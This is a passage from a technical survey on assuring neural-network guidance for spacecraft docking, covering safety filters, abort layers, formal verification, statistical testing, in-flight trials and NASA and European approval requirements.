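A filter, like a planner, can have limits that no single command satisfies together, such as a speed limit and a plume rule close to the port. A switching filter needs a fixed order of priority for its limits. Dunlap and colleagues gave the distance-dependent speed limit precedence over the speed cap. An optimising filter can turn the less important limits into penalties, as Meinert and colleagues did with the condition that draws the chaser to its decision point. Neither method resolves a conflict between two limits that both prevent collisions.

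Engineers can look for such conflicts before flight. *Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection* (2023) did this for several spacecraft inspecting a target together. In Monte Carlo simulations, a single central filter kept all the spacecraft safe in every case, but giving each spacecraft its own filter failed in some cases. Since simulation can miss cases, the software still needs a response for when the solver finds no answer. The 2022 tutorial calls for switching to a backup controller, which in docking would command a retreat or an abort.

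### Safe but stuck

A chaser can also satisfy every limit but never reach its docking point. In the docking task of *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, the chaser starts on the opposite side of a keep-out sphere from its docking point. If a poor network steers straight for the docking point, the filter can stop the chaser at the sphere, where the network may keep commanding it forward. The paper therefore calls its filter "a soft assurance, not a guarantee".

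Docking complicates this problem because the chaser has to touch the target without hitting it too fast. A filter designed for the worst disturbance brakes as if something were always pushing the chaser towards the target, so the chaser may stop short when nothing is. Breeden and Panagou (2021), in *Guaranteed Safe Spacecraft Docking with Control Barrier Functions*, solve this by treating docking as a controlled collision within a range of speeds. They enlarge the safe set to include contact at up to the maximum speed, then have the controller meet the barrier condition exactly rather than with a margin. This keeps the chaser moving towards the port, and they prove that it makes contact in finite time, within the permitted speeds, under any disturbance up to the assumed size.

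The proof requires a wide enough range of contact speeds. If h measures distance, the condition is

v_max − v_min > 2w

where w is the largest error in the chaser's estimated rate of motion. For the docking standard's range of 5 to 10 cm/s, w must be below 2.5 cm/s. There is also a price for learned guidance. Because the controller has to meet the condition exactly, it dictates the closing motion, and the guidance no longer has a free choice there. The proof of arrival therefore does not carry over to an arbitrary neural network with a filter behind it.

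Another solution is to replace the guidance. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish recovery guardrails, which only prevent a particular violation, from reversionary ones, which switch to a simpler controller that can finish the mission. Switching to model-based guidance could allow a chaser stuck at the edge of a keep-out zone to still dock that day.

### The abort layer underneath

A filter adds code, cost and new ways to fail. The 2022 tutorial advises against using one if a simple controller can do the job or if engineers can test the main controller exhaustively. Where a filter is worthwhile, it reduces the number of aborts, but it cannot replace a separate abort layer, which still works if the navigation estimate or the filter's solver fails. The abort layer can also end an approach if the chaser has made no progress for an hour, even though the filter has worked correctly.

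Engineers have to set the filter's speed limit and the abort limit together. The filter often holds the chaser close to its limit for minutes at a time, so if the abort limit were the same, sensor noise would trigger the aborts that the filter was meant to prevent. The abort limit therefore has to be higher. There is plenty of room for this at 100 m, but the docking standard allows at most 10 cm/s at the port, so the filter has to hold the chaser well below that speed to leave room for an abort limit in between.

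## How learned guidance is tested before and during flight

A filter or an abort layer can stop unsafe guidance, but each intervention uses fuel or time, and a chaser whose guidance needs constant correction may never dock. Engineers therefore need to know how well the learned guidance works without them. They can try to prove that it stays within a limit, simulate many approaches, run it on flight hardware, and finally fly it. Each stage is more realistic than the last but covers fewer situations. A proof covers every starting state in a region, a simulation campaign might cover hundreds of thousands of approaches, and a flight programme covers only a few.

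### Carrying bounds through a network

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a property, instead of testing a sample of cases. For docking, engineers want to prove a safety property, such as "the chaser never exceeds the speed limit", and a liveness property, such as "the chaser eventually docks".

The most direct method follows a whole range of inputs through the network. Each node multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum. Suppose a node computes tanh(0.1x − 2v − 2), where the distance x is between 24 and 26 m and the speed v is between 0.1 and 0.2 m/s. The sum is then between 0 and 0.4, and because tanh increases with its input, the node's output is between 0 and 0.38. Repeating this for every node in every layer gives a range that contains every thrust command the network can give for those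 inputs.

To cover an approach, the software combines these bounds with the equations of motion:

1. It starts with a box of possible positions and velocities.
2. It carries the box through the network to find the range of possible thrust commands.
3. It applies the equations of motion for one control step, which gives a region containing every possible next state.
4. It checks that region against the limits and repeats the process from there.

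If every region stays within the limits, no starting state in the box can lead to a violation during the steps covered. The regions have to be overestimates, and the excess can grow very quickly. For example, suppose x lies between −1 and 1 m and the controller halves it at each step by commanding a change of −0.5x. A method that tracks only ranges treats x and the command as unrelated, so it adds the ranges −1 to 1 and −0.5 to 0.5 and gets −1.5 to 1.5. After 40 steps, its region extends to 11 million metres, although the real value is practically zero.

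Expressing every quantity as a polynomial in the starting state, plus a small error range, lets related terms cancel. *POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to a docking network with two layers of 64 nodes. The simulated chaser moved in two dimensions and started anywhere in a 2 m square, between 24 and 26 m from the target along each axis, always with the same velocity. The team proved in about 45 seconds that it would obey a distance-dependent speed limit for 120 control steps. Two of the six other programs they tried also found a proof. Of the four that did not, two had run for more than 50 minutes.

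### A docking problem that remains unsolved

A larger version of this problem appears in an annual verification contest, which Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) describe in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*. The network has two layers of 256 nodes. The chaser starts between 70 and 106 m from the target along each of two axes, moving at up to 0.28 m/s along each, and must obey this limit for 40 seconds:

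v ≤ 0.2 + 2n·r

This speed limit has half the slope of the one in Dunlap and colleagues' paper. None of the four programs in the 2026 contest proved that the network obeys it from all the original starting states. One program's region grew out of control, even though the simulated approaches looked stable. Another program succeeded only after its developers halved the range of starting speeds on each axis, which left a quarter of the original starting states.

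Sasaki and colleagues blame the form of the speed limit, which is not linear in position and velocity. The choice of starting states probably contributes too. At the nearest corner of the starting box, the chaser is 99 m from the target, and the speed limit is 0.403 m/s. The fastest permitted starting speed is 0.396 m/s, which leaves a margin of 7 mm/s, so even a slight overestimate exceeds the limit. Halving the starting speeds raises the margin to about 0.2 m/s.

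A full proof would still establish little about docking, because it would cover only 40 seconds of flight. In that time, a chaser starting from that corner and obeying the limit can travel only about 16 m of the 99 m, which leaves it more than 80 m from the target.

### Certificates and their cost

Engineers can also look for a certificate, a function V that assigns a number to every state. V must be below some level c at every permitted start and above c at every unsafe state, and it must fall by at least a fixed amount at each step until the chaser docks. The chaser then cannot reach an unsafe state. If V also has a lowest possible value, it cannot fall forever, so the chaser must eventually dock. The software checks a single step from every state in the region instead of following the chaser step by step.

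*Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) reports that, in 4,000 random simulations of each network design, even small networks learned to dock reliably, but even large ones were not robustly safe. The chaser often flew in irregular spirals, which made it hard to prove properties by induction, a method that shows good behaviour over several steps implies good behaviour at the next. *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (2024) compares verification methods on the same two-dimensional problem. Induction guaranteed arrival when the team also trained the network to be easy to verify. Certificates guaranteed both arrival and safety, while tracking regions of possible states step by step guaranteed neither.

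These are substantial results on a small problem. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025), on a US Air Force research programme, calls the two-dimensional docking proof state of the art but says such methods are still limited to few inputs and outputs and fairly simple dynamics. Verification is already difficult in three dimensions. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025), the certificate for a satellite rendezvous with six position and velocity values was itself a neural network. Checking a version with eight layers of 16 nodes had not finished after two hours. The paper proposes checking the certificate during flight instead, up to 200 steps, or 20 seconds, ahead. This calculation is much easier, but it provides a warning during the approach rather than a guarantee before launch.

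*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) explains that exact verification of a neural network is NP-complete and that, in the worst case, the work can double with each added node. The paper therefore puts the practical limit at a few thousand nodes. Many docking networks are smaller than that, but they are hard to verify because they run in a control loop. The verification software has to carry its bounds through the network again at every control step, and each pass makes the bounds somewhat looser.

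Proofs of weaker properties scale further. Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, bound how strongly a controlled system reacts to disturbances. Their most precise method ran out of memory on a laptop between 3,000 and 4,000 nodes, but a looser one handled 5,000 layers of 50 nodes. They applied both to a simulated docking in which a network with two layers of 256 nodes adds corrections to a conventional linear controller. If d_k is an unwanted thrust at step k and e_k is the resulting change in the chaser's position and velocity, they proved that

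√(Σ|e_k|²) ≤ 1.23 √(Σ|d_k|²)

even if the thrusters are up to 5% too strong or too weak. A steady push of 0.1 N for 100 one-second steps makes the right-hand side 1.23, so at no moment would it move the chaser more than 1.23 m from its undisturbed path. Engineers could use such a figure to narrow a planned corridor. But the proof does not include a keep-out zone or a speed limit, and the model lets the thrusters supply as much force as the controller commands.

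### Trusting the proof

Verification software can also contain errors. When Wang, Zhou and colleagues compared programs in 2023, the regions that one program calculated for a simulated quadcopter did not contain its flight paths, so any proof based on those regions would have been invalid.

Jain, Sanchez-Hurtado and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Evolution*, deal with this problem and the size of neural networks together, by using AI only during design. A language model proposes numbers for a simple control law u = Kz, where z is the chaser's state, and for a certificate V = zᵀPz. Under linear equations of motion, the next state is (A + BK)z, so V falls at every step if the matrix

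P − (A + BK)ᵀP(A + BK)

is positive definite. A computer can check this in milliseconds using exact fractions, which have no rounding errors. The best designs also get a proof that Lean, a widely used proof checker, confirms independently. Nobody has to trust the language model, because a wrong proposal fails the check.

One of their docking experiments suggests that engineers should consider provability from the start. Each round of the search began with a set of designs kept from the previous round. When the search reserved half of that set for designs that had passed the check, every run produced new provable designs. Without that rule, no run did, and a later attempt to find certificates succeeded for only 2 of 9,399 controllers. The language model mattered less, since a conventional optimiser with the same objective did about as well on docking. The main drawback is limited flexibility.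 A linear law has no term for a keep-out zone, so it suits a straight final approach better than a flight around the target.

### How many clean simulations are enough

For networks and conditions beyond the reach of proof, engineers rely on Monte Carlo simulation. If the guidance fails in a fraction p of approaches, the chance that N independent simulations all succeed is (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the rule of three:

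p < 3/N, with 95% confidence

If N simulated approaches produce no failures, engineers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/N, where the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, about −3. To show that guidance fails in fewer than 1 in 100,000 approaches, they therefore need about 300,000 simulations without a failure. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/N, and the same claim then requires some 474,000 runs. If each approach lasts an hour, 300,000 of them would take 34 years in real time, so engineers need simulators that run much faster than that.

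The bound applies only to the simulated conditions. DART's team could have run a million simulations without finding the fault that caused the spacecraft's collision, because their simulated GPS receiver measured velocity perfectly. The runs also have to use the exact network that will fly, because training starts from random weights and the same recipe can produce networks of very different quality. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* describes a docking design that had the best single score, 0.33 (lower is better), but averaged 0.61 when retrained from ten new random starts. The team chose a wider network that averaged 0.38 and varied much less. Engineers therefore have to restart the count of clean runs from zero after any retraining, and also after choosing the best of several networks if they used those runs to choose it.

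### Searching for failures

Random simulation is inefficient at finding rare failures. Sasaki and colleagues describe a contest problem about a simplified aeroplane with six uncertain starting values. Three programs showed within seven seconds that its network breaks a limit. One did so by starting the aeroplane with all six values at their highest. A random draw has only a one in a million chance of putting all six in the top tenth of their ranges.

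Engineers can search for failures more systematically in two ways. Combinatorial testing covers every pair of settings, such as a weak thruster together with low sunlight. With ten factors at three levels each, there are 59,049 possible combinations, but fewer than 20 well-chosen tests include every pair. These tests can still miss a failure that needs three particular settings at once. Adaptive stress testing trains a second program to make the guidance fail by choosing disturbances such as sensor noise and thrust errors. The program receives a reward for causing a failure and a larger one if the disturbances were likely, so it tends to find the failures most likely to happen in practice.

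These searches give engineers specific cases to fix but not a failure rate, because the cases are not chosen at random. A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret, since the guidance may be good or the search may be poor. Engineers therefore need to search for faults, fix them, and then run a new set of random simulations to estimate how often the corrected guidance fails.

### How a good score can hide a violation

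A test also has to measure the right quantity. In the docking task of *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, the chaser starts 40 to 110 m from the target and has 2,400 seconds, or 240 steps, to get around the keep-out sphere, which has a 5 m radius, and reach its docking point. The score is

mean final distance from the docking point in metres + 10 × mean fraction of steps inside the keep-out zone

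and the aim was 0.7 or less. The paper explains the factor of 10 as a way to stop the network from buying accuracy with violations. It works if most approaches cut through the zone. But the score is an average over 128 test approaches, and one bad approach barely changes it. A chaser that flew straight through the middle of the sphere at a steady speed would spend between 8% and 21% of its steps inside. If it did so in one approach out of 128, the score would rise by less than 0.02. A network could therefore fly through the target's keep-out zone and still easily meet the aim.

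The team avoided this problem by separately requiring that the chaser spend no steps inside the zone. This requirement greatly changed which designs they could accept. The shortest safe path runs along the edge of the sphere, so small errors push the chaser inside, and even well-trained networks entered the zone when the team switched off the run-time filter. All ten retrained versions of the final network met the requirement with the filter on, so this result applies only to the network and filter together. By the rule of three, 128 approaches without entering the zone are also still consistent with a failure rate of up to 2.3%.

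For docking, engineers should report the smallest clearance and the highest speed relative to the limit in the worst approach, alongside the average accuracy. Average accuracy can be high even if one approach was unsafe, and the worst-case figures are just as easy to record.

### From the flight processor to the robot arm

Simulations on an ordinary computer leave out the spacecraft's own electronics. The next tests add real parts in stages.

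| Test | Real parts | What it can reveal | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor in the loop | Flight computer | Late commands, wrong data formats, programming errors | Real sensors and thrusters |
| Hardware in the loop | Also control electronics, sensors or actuators | Faulty connections, slow or weak actuators | Physical motion of the spacecraft |
| Air bearing | A vehicle that moves almost without friction | Effects of real thrust, rotation and contact | Free motion in all directions, orbital drift |
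| Robot arms | Models of the two spacecraft in relative motion | Camera errors, effects of noise | Motion caused by real thrusters |

According to Hobbs and colleagues, traditional spacecraft tests often feed the software recorded data. These tests show that the program runs, but not how its commands would affect the spacecraft's motion, because the recording stays the same whatever the software commands. They therefore want every test to be closed-loop, so that each command changes the simulated motion and thus the next measurement. A network that always commands thrust slightly too late might look fine on recorded data but make the spacecraft oscillate in a closed-loop test.

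Air bearings come in two main forms. A ball joint lets a test vehicle turn almost freely, which suits attitude control. A flat slab, like the one in the CORTEX trials, is suited to testing the last metres of an approach because vehicles can slide and collide on it. Contact is hard to simulate, and physical tests can expose mistakes in the capture mechanism as well as in the guidance.

In laboratory tests, robot arms move models of the spacecraft along paths from a simulation. These tests are useful mainly for checking cameras, which need a real object under real light. Laboratories often shrink the distances so that, for example, 1 km in orbit becomes 1 m in the room. At that scale, an error of 1 cm in the arm's position becomes 10 m in the simulated orbit. Hobbs and colleagues see this as a useful test of whether the guidance can tolerate noise. But a 10 m error is far too large for testing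 the last few metres before contact, which requires a scale close to full size.

Few learned docking systems have gone through all these tests. Banker and colleagues, for example, are still building the laboratory where they plan to test their learned guidance and camera navigation together with real hardware.

### A pointing network from simulation to orbit

Hobbs and colleagues took a learned controller through most of this sequence and then flew it, though its task was pointing a satellite rather than docking. The spacecraft was a 6U CubeSat, about the size of a large shoebox. Its network had to keep a sensor within 30° of a chosen direction and at least 45° away from the Sun. The network produced a series of target attitudes, called waypoints, and the satellite's ordinary control system turned it towards each one.

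The team trained the network in a simulator based on textbook equations and used the same simulator for combinatorial and adaptive stress testing. They then ran a more detailed simulation of the satellite. Before the flight, they ran thousands of the simple simulations, ten tests with the flight processor, and eight that added a copy of the satellite's attitude control board. They did not use robot arms in testing because the network did not use a camera.

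The processor tests exposed two problems that had not appeared in the simulations. The waypoint calculation contained an error, and the network sent waypoints too often, which left the satellite too little time to settle after each turn. Neither problem was in the network's weights, so a proof about the network alone would not have revealed either one.

Eight or ten tests are far too few to establish a failure rate. If ten randomly chosen tests all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence, and with eight tests it could be as high as 31%. Hardware tests at this scale are useful for finding faults that affect nearly every run, such as the waypoint error. Engineers still have to use simulation to estimate how often rare failures occur, and hardware tests help by showing whether the simulator is accurate.

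In orbit, the satellite held its direction and turned away when the Sun came too close, much as it had in the ground tests. The attitude in the simulations usually stayed within 5° of the flight data, with the largest differences just after big turns. The team ran these simulations after the flight so they could use the satellite's actual starting conditions, which cannot be known precisely in advance. The match therefore shows that the simulators represented this satellite well, but not that anyone could have predicted the flight in detail beforehand.

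The satellite's design also included a run-time filter, but Hobbs and colleagues left the analysis of its performance to later work.

### Predicting when a network will do badly

A performance monitor estimates whether a network is about to stop doing its job, rather than checking commands against limits, as a filter does, or checking a camera's range estimate. Hobbs and colleagues tested a monitor called BetterNet, which uses the network's activations, the numbers its hidden nodes produce while computing an output. Before the flight, the team fitted a statistical model that relates the activations in simulated runs to how well those runs went. For a new set of activations, BetterNet estimates the probability that the network will meet its requirements. It also gives an outlier score, which rises when the activations are unlike any in the simulations, making the prediction less reliable.

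The team tested BetterNet on data from the flight. About 1,250 seconds into the test, the satellite stopped meeting its 30° pointing requirement because it was turning away from the Sun. BetterNet's predicted performance had started to fall about 350 seconds earlier, at around 900 seconds. The outlier score correctly stayed low because the simulations had included similar situations. At 10 cm/s, a chaser covers 35 m in 350 seconds, so a warning that early would leave plenty of time to retreat.

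This was a single, unusually predictable event, though. When the Sun is within 15° of the chosen direction, no attitude can be both within 30° of that direction and 45° from the Sun, so the network had not made a mistake. The Sun's position is known in advance, and a simple geometric calculation could have given the same warning. A monitor like BetterNet would be most valuable for failures that cannot be calculated this way, but one flight does not show how many of those it would catch or how often it would raise a false alarm. Problems near a docking port can also develop in seconds.

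### Shadow mode

Hobbs and colleagues describe a "trust gap", in which operators will not fly AI that has had too little testing, and their refusal keeps it from getting enough. Shadow mode is one way to narrow this gap. The network runs on board during a real approach with real sensor data, but other guidance flies the spacecraft. The computer records the network's commands without carrying them out.

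Running the network during flight without using its commands exposes it to real lighting, sensor noise and computer delays at almost no risk, provided it cannot slow down the software controlling the spacecraft. Engineers can check whether its commands arrive on time, whether any would have exceeded a limit, and where they differ from the commands actually used. A difference is not necessarily an error, since two good paths to the same port may need different thrust.

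Shadow mode has the same weakness as tests on recorded data. It doesn't show how the network would handle the results of its own decisions, because the other guidance keeps bringing the chaser back to a good path. Suppose the network's commands differ from the flown ones by a steady 1 mm/s², which looks trivial in a log. If the network had been in control, after a minute the chaser would have been moving 6 cm/s faster or slower and been 1.8 m from the flown path. Engineers can't tell from the log whether the network's next commands would have corrected this or made it worse.

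Engineers can recover part of the missing information on the ground by starting simulations from states recorded during the flight and letting the network control the simulated spacecraft from there. If sensor data from a shadow flight match the simulated data, the 300,000 simulated approaches also become more credible. The network must still be tested in control of the real spacecraft at some point.

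### Learned control in flight

The first flights have given networks control where a mistake would do little harm. A network has flown the Astrobee robot inside the space station, where an astronaut could catch it. Satellite tests have focused on attitude control. The University of Würzburg has demonstrated a network that sends commands directly to a satellite's reaction wheels and magnetic coils. Hobbs and colleagues flew a CubeSat whose network set waypoints for an ordinary controller. This limits what a bad network can do, but it also means the flight provides no evidence about networks that control actuators directly.

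The evidence from pointing applies only partly to docking. It supports the test methods, the use of networks on flight computers and the accuracy of attitude simulators, but it does not cover thruster firings close to another spacecraft, relative navigation or contact.

Retraining also makes testing harder. Hobbs and colleagues expect operators to begin by training networks only on the ground and leaving them unchanged in flight, which allows plenty of time for tests. Later, operators may continue training on the ground with new flight data and occasionally send up revised networks. Each revision is a different network, so earlier proofs and successful test runs no longer apply, although engineers can reuse the simulators and hardware rigs. If a spacecraft eventually trains its own network in orbit, engineers will have little opportunity to test the result before it takes control, and safety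 will depend heavily on monitors and filters. Hobbs and colleagues' framework does not cover how to verify that kind of learning.

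## Safety requirements and the case for approval

A spacecraft needs permission to approach another spacecraft, even if its guidance network has passed every test. How hard this permission is to get depends mostly on whether the target has a crew. For a crewed station, the chaser's builder must satisfy a review panel under detailed written rules. A company that wants to service an uncrewed satellite must satisfy a licensing authority and the satellite's owner, and many of the technical standards it could follow are voluntary.

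### Who can refuse an approach

NASA's station programme is responsible for the safety of the whole International Space Station complex. NASA's *ISS Safety Requirements Document* (2019) covers visiting vehicles as well as the station's own equipment, and NASA enforces it through contracts. A safety review panel decides which requirements apply to a vehicle and whether its builder has met them. The panel can also add its own audits and inspections. Partner agencies such as ESA and JAXA may use their own safety processes where the station programme has agreed that these are at least as strict.

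A builder that cannot meet a requirement can file a non-compliance report, and the station programme may then accept the extra risk.

A spacecraft that flies NASA astronauts on a NASA mission also needs a human-rating certification from the agency's Administrator. This certification does not replace the station's approval, and under its human-rating procedures NASA still requires the spacecraft to meet the station's interface requirements for visiting vehicles.

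For commercial vehicles such as Dragon, Cygnus and Starliner, those requirements are in SSP 50808. Under NASA's *Crew Transportation Operations Standards* (2015), SSP 50808 takes precedence over the Standards themselves while a vehicle is arriving, docked or leaving. It also contains the plume and trajectory limits that help determine how close a capsule may fly around the station. A builder therefore cannot work from NASA's general standards alone. In slides on gaps in those standards, NASA (2025) notes that many requirements from the Shuttle, station and commercial crew programmes exist only in the programmes' own documents.

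People can still withhold approval on the day of the docking. NASA's requirements for commercial crew flights allow the capsule to begin its final approach only after both the spacecraft and Mission Control in Houston have approved. When an uncrewed vehicle approaches a crewed one, the crew must also be able to intervene. A draft of the human-rating standard that NASA (2023) approved in December of that year requires that, at a minimum, the crew be able to command the approaching vehicle to hold, continue or break away.

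### From a hazard to three controls

The builder starts with a hazard analysis, which lists what could go wrong, how bad it would be and what prevents it. NASA sorts the hazards into three classes.

| Severity | Examples | What the design must survive | Controls needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Bruises; damage to equipment that creates no worse hazard | Builder's own analysis | Builder's own practices |
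| Critical | Injury that needs a second crew member's help; loss of an uncrewed cargo ship or a docking port | Any one failure or operator error | Two |
| Catastrophic | Disabling or fatal injury; loss of the station or of a vehicle that carries crew | Any two failures or errors | Three |

A guidance fault is a critical hazard if it makes a cargo ship drift away and its operators lose it. The same fault is a catastrophic hazard if it could make the ship hit the station hard enough to disable it. In that case, NASA requires that "no combination of two failures, or two operator errors, or one of each" lead to that outcome.

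NASA makes an exception for parts that a builder cannot sensibly duplicate, such as pressure vessels and the spacecraft's structure, if the builder makes them much stronger than necessary and proves it. Guidance software is not among NASA's examples, and it is hard to see how it could be, because a neural network has no margin comparable to the one engineers can calculate between a tank's operating pressure and the pressure that would burst it.

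Suppose a cargo ship's learned guidance commands thrust towards the station. If the review panel counts this as a failure, the ship needs two independent controls behind its guidance, such as an onboard abort layer and an abort command from the station's crew. With only one abort layer, a fault in that layer would be the second failure, and the ship would hit the station. If the panel gives the guidance no credit and assumes that it will eventually misbehave, the ship needs three such controls.

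Controls count separately only if they are independent, which NASA defines to mean that "no single credible failure, event, or environment can eliminate more than one control". Three faults show how hard this requirement is to meet.

| Fault | Learned guidance | Onboard abort layer | Crew's abort command |
|---|---|---|---|
| False range from the main navigation | Fails | Works if it has its own range sensor | Works if the crew judges from its own camera |
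| Main computer crashes | Fails | Works if it has its own computer | Works if the command bypasses the main computer |
| Propellant runs out | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Separate sensors protect against the false range reading, and separate computers protect against the computer crash. But all three controls fail if the spacecraft runs out of propellant, so the builder has to protect a reserve.

Backup copies of the same software also add little to the case for approval. NASA warns in the draft human-rating standard that identical backups can be useless in conditions that nobody anticipated.

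Two other station rules affect the abort layer's sensors. Hazard controls must work in the worst environment they will meet, so a camera in the abort layer would have to work in the worst glare and shadow of the approach. If services from the station suddenly stop, a vehicle must also remain safe without help from any crew, unless the station programme has agreed to guarantee those services. An abort layer that relied on relative GPS alone would need such a guarantee.

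The commercial crew requirements are more flexible than the station's. NASA asks for tolerance of at least one failure and lets the builder determine the number through analysis. For guidance and control during the return to Earth, the capsule must tolerate two failures, or one if its backup works in a different way. That requirement does not cover docking, so the firm requirement to tolerate two failures during docking comes from the station's rules.

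### When an abort counts as a control

An abort layer helps the case for approval only if the panel counts it. Under its commercial crew requirements, NASA gives no credit towards failure tolerance for launch aborts, fire extinguishers or other emergency equipment, which limit the harm after something has gone wrong.

Under the draft human-rating standard, ending a mission early with the spacecraft's normal systems can count as a control because it prevents the catastrophe. Pulling a crew away from an exploding rocket does not count because it does not prevent the explosion. By the same reasoning, breaking off a docking before contact should count, but an escape burn after the chaser has struck the station should not. It is less clear whether using thrusters that exist only for emergencies would count, so the builder would need to settle this with the panel early in the design.

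NASA distinguishes functions that must work from functions that must not, and an escape burn is both at different times. It must work when the chaser is in danger, but it must not start while the chaser is attached to the station or while an astronaut is working beside it. Adding a second way to activate the burn makes it more likely to start when the crew needs it, but also more likely to start by accident. The ATV's two-command emergency departure was a compromise between these risks.

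A chaser's safety computer has to keep working after it detects a fault, because a chaser that shuts down on a collision course will hit its target. For many other computer systems, shutting down is the safe response. It usually leaves the equipment unusable after the first failure, as NASA notes, but that is acceptable for equipment such as a laboratory furnace.

### Software levels and independent checks

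NASA acknowledges in its draft human-rating standard that, for complex software, it is "very difficult to definitively prove the absence of hazardous behavior". It therefore requires the spacecraft to be able to limit the harm if software misbehaves, including when a program keeps running but gives wrong outputs. The standard applies to a conventional program of half a million lines as well as to neural networks.

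How much scrutiny software gets depends on the harm it could do. NASA's highest software class, Class A, is for human-rated spacecraft. European space standards use four categories, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to D, where it would be minor. Software that would otherwise be in category A can drop to B if another control would prevent the catastrophe, but if that control is also software, it has to be in category A. Under the European standards, an abort layer can therefore lower the guidance software by one category, but the guidance still needs a great deal of safety evidence.

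NASA's *Software Certification in Human-Rated Missions* is a checklist of the evidence a project needs before such software can fly. It draws on the agency's general software rules and the station's separate requirements for computer-based control systems. The people responsible for the mission also have to accept whatever risk remains.

Some of this evidence should come from outside the design team. NASA recommends that people independent of the designers plan the checks, and that tests confirm that the system achieves what it is supposed to, because the design itself may be wrong. In their 2022 tutorial, Hobbs and colleagues similarly distinguish verification, which checks whether engineers built the system right, from validation, which checks whether they built the right system. DART's undersized sphere matched its specification, so only validation could have caught the error.

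### Approval in stages

The panel reviews a vehicle several times as the design develops, and the builder should identify the safety-critical features by the first or second review. Identifying them early matters for learned guidance because a late objection could force the builder to add a sensor or computer to a finished spacecraft.

Flight demonstrations then clear the spacecraft to approach in stages, as when the first ATV performed an escape burn and the first crewed Dragon reversed its approach. NASA's operations standards recommend "continuous abort coverage throughout the mission" and an analysis of every planned breakout near another spacecraft. Although these are only recommended practices, NASA reviews a company's operations against them.

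The approval process changes with experience. NASA's *Crew Transportation System Certification of Flight Readiness Plan* (2022) includes revisions from March 2021 that drew on four flights, including the 2019 Starliner test, in which the mission clock was wrong.

An approved vehicle needs another assessment before it flies again, even if nothing has changed, and a significant modification can send it back through the full series of reviews. The panel could reasonably treat a retrained network as a significant modification. The builder's best reply would be that the abort layer has not changed and does not depend on the network. Whether that is enough depends on how much the panel's first approval relied on the guidance.

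### Fewer binding rules for uncrewed targets

National governments, rather than a station programme, oversee private companies that want to refuel satellites or remove dead ones. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty requires countries to authorise and supervise their companies' activities in space, and each country does this under its own law. The Space Industry Act 2018 regulates all spaceflight activities carried out in Britain. The UK government (2021) issued guidance for companies that need an orbital operator licence, with an annex of best-practice standards and examples of the reporting conditions that a licence may contain.

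The owner of a working satellite can refuse an approach by not signing a contract. Approaching a dead satellite or spent rocket stage still requires consent, because under the treaty the country that registered the object keeps jurisdiction over it. An insurer cannot forbid an approach, but it can stop the mission by refusing cover where a licence or contract requires insurance. Owners and insurers can both demand evidence about the guidance, but neither has to publish what it asked for or why it was satisfied.

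A collision between two uncrewed satellites would not be catastrophic under the station's definitions, because that class covers harm to people, the station, crewed vehicles and major ground facilities. This fits the view of Comellini, Casu and colleagues that a servicing spacecraft should be able to abort after any single failure. The definitions don't cover where the debris goes, and some of it could threaten a crewed station.

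Several newer texts are meant to fill the gap. ISO 24330, *Space systems — Rendezvous and Proximity Operations (RPO) and On Orbit Servicing (OOS)* (2022), grew out of drafts by an industry group of 26 companies. It is voluntary and only 19 pages long. Its sections cover software design and verification, trajectories, collision avoidance, in-orbit checks, the contract with the client, and liability and insurance. ISO describes it as the highest-level standard for the field, to which others will add detail. None of its section headings mentions machine learning or an independent abort monitor, so a company could follow the standard and still have to work out how to justify learned guidance.

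ESA's guidelines are more specific about the spacecraft's approach. They set conditions on lighting (2018) and on aborting without an outside command (2024), which apply whether or not the spacecraft uses machine learning for guidance. Such guidelines become binding when ESA writes them into a mission's contract.

In 2024, Europe's space standards body published a handbook that advises engineers on how to develop and verify machine learning functions for space projects. As a handbook, it contains no binding requirements, so a builder can use it to organise the evidence but cannot win approval by citing it.

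The closest match to a learned guidance program with a fixed abort layer is an aviation standard, F3269, which the American standards organisation ASTM published in 2017 and revised in 2021. It describes how to pair a complex function that engineers cannot fully verify with a trusted monitor, which hands control to a recovery function before the aircraft exceeds its safe limits. The standard is voluntary, though a regulator can accept it as a way of meeting a legal requirement. A spacecraft builder must still design a safe escape, which is the hardest part, because an aircraft in trouble can often climb or circle, while a chaser's escape depends on its orbit and its distance from the target.

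### An argument that leaves the guidance unproved

Builders of learned guidance would like a panel to accept roughly this argument:

1. The abort limits cover every way in which the chaser could endanger the target.
2. The abort layer detects every crossing of those limits in time.
3. A safe escape exists from every state in which the abort layer might take over.
4. Nothing the guidance does can prevent that escape.
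5. The escape leaves the chaser somewhere safe until people can take over.

If all five statements are true, any guidance can be used without proof that it is safe. One advantage of this argument, as Hobbs and colleagues point out, is that checking the safety layer does not get harder as the main controller grows more complex. Another is that engineers need not repeat the check when they change the controller. However, each statement can be false, and some are false during part of every docking.

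**Covering every danger** is easier if engineers list what the thrusters could do, rather than everything that could go wrong inside a network whose behaviour nobody can predict. The guidance can affect the target only through its commands, which are mostly for thrust. Engineers can therefore start from the worst that the thrusters could do at each distance: push the chaser towards the target, spin it, blow exhaust at the target or waste propellant. The list is short, but limits on distance and closing speed cover only the push towards the target.

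Detecting a fault in time depends on the sensors, as DART showed, and on how quickly the fault develops. NASA acknowledges in its draft human-rating standard that some dangerous faults cannot be detected or isolated soon enough to prevent their consequences. For each fault, the builder has to show that the chaser would still be far enough from the target when the abort layer reacted.

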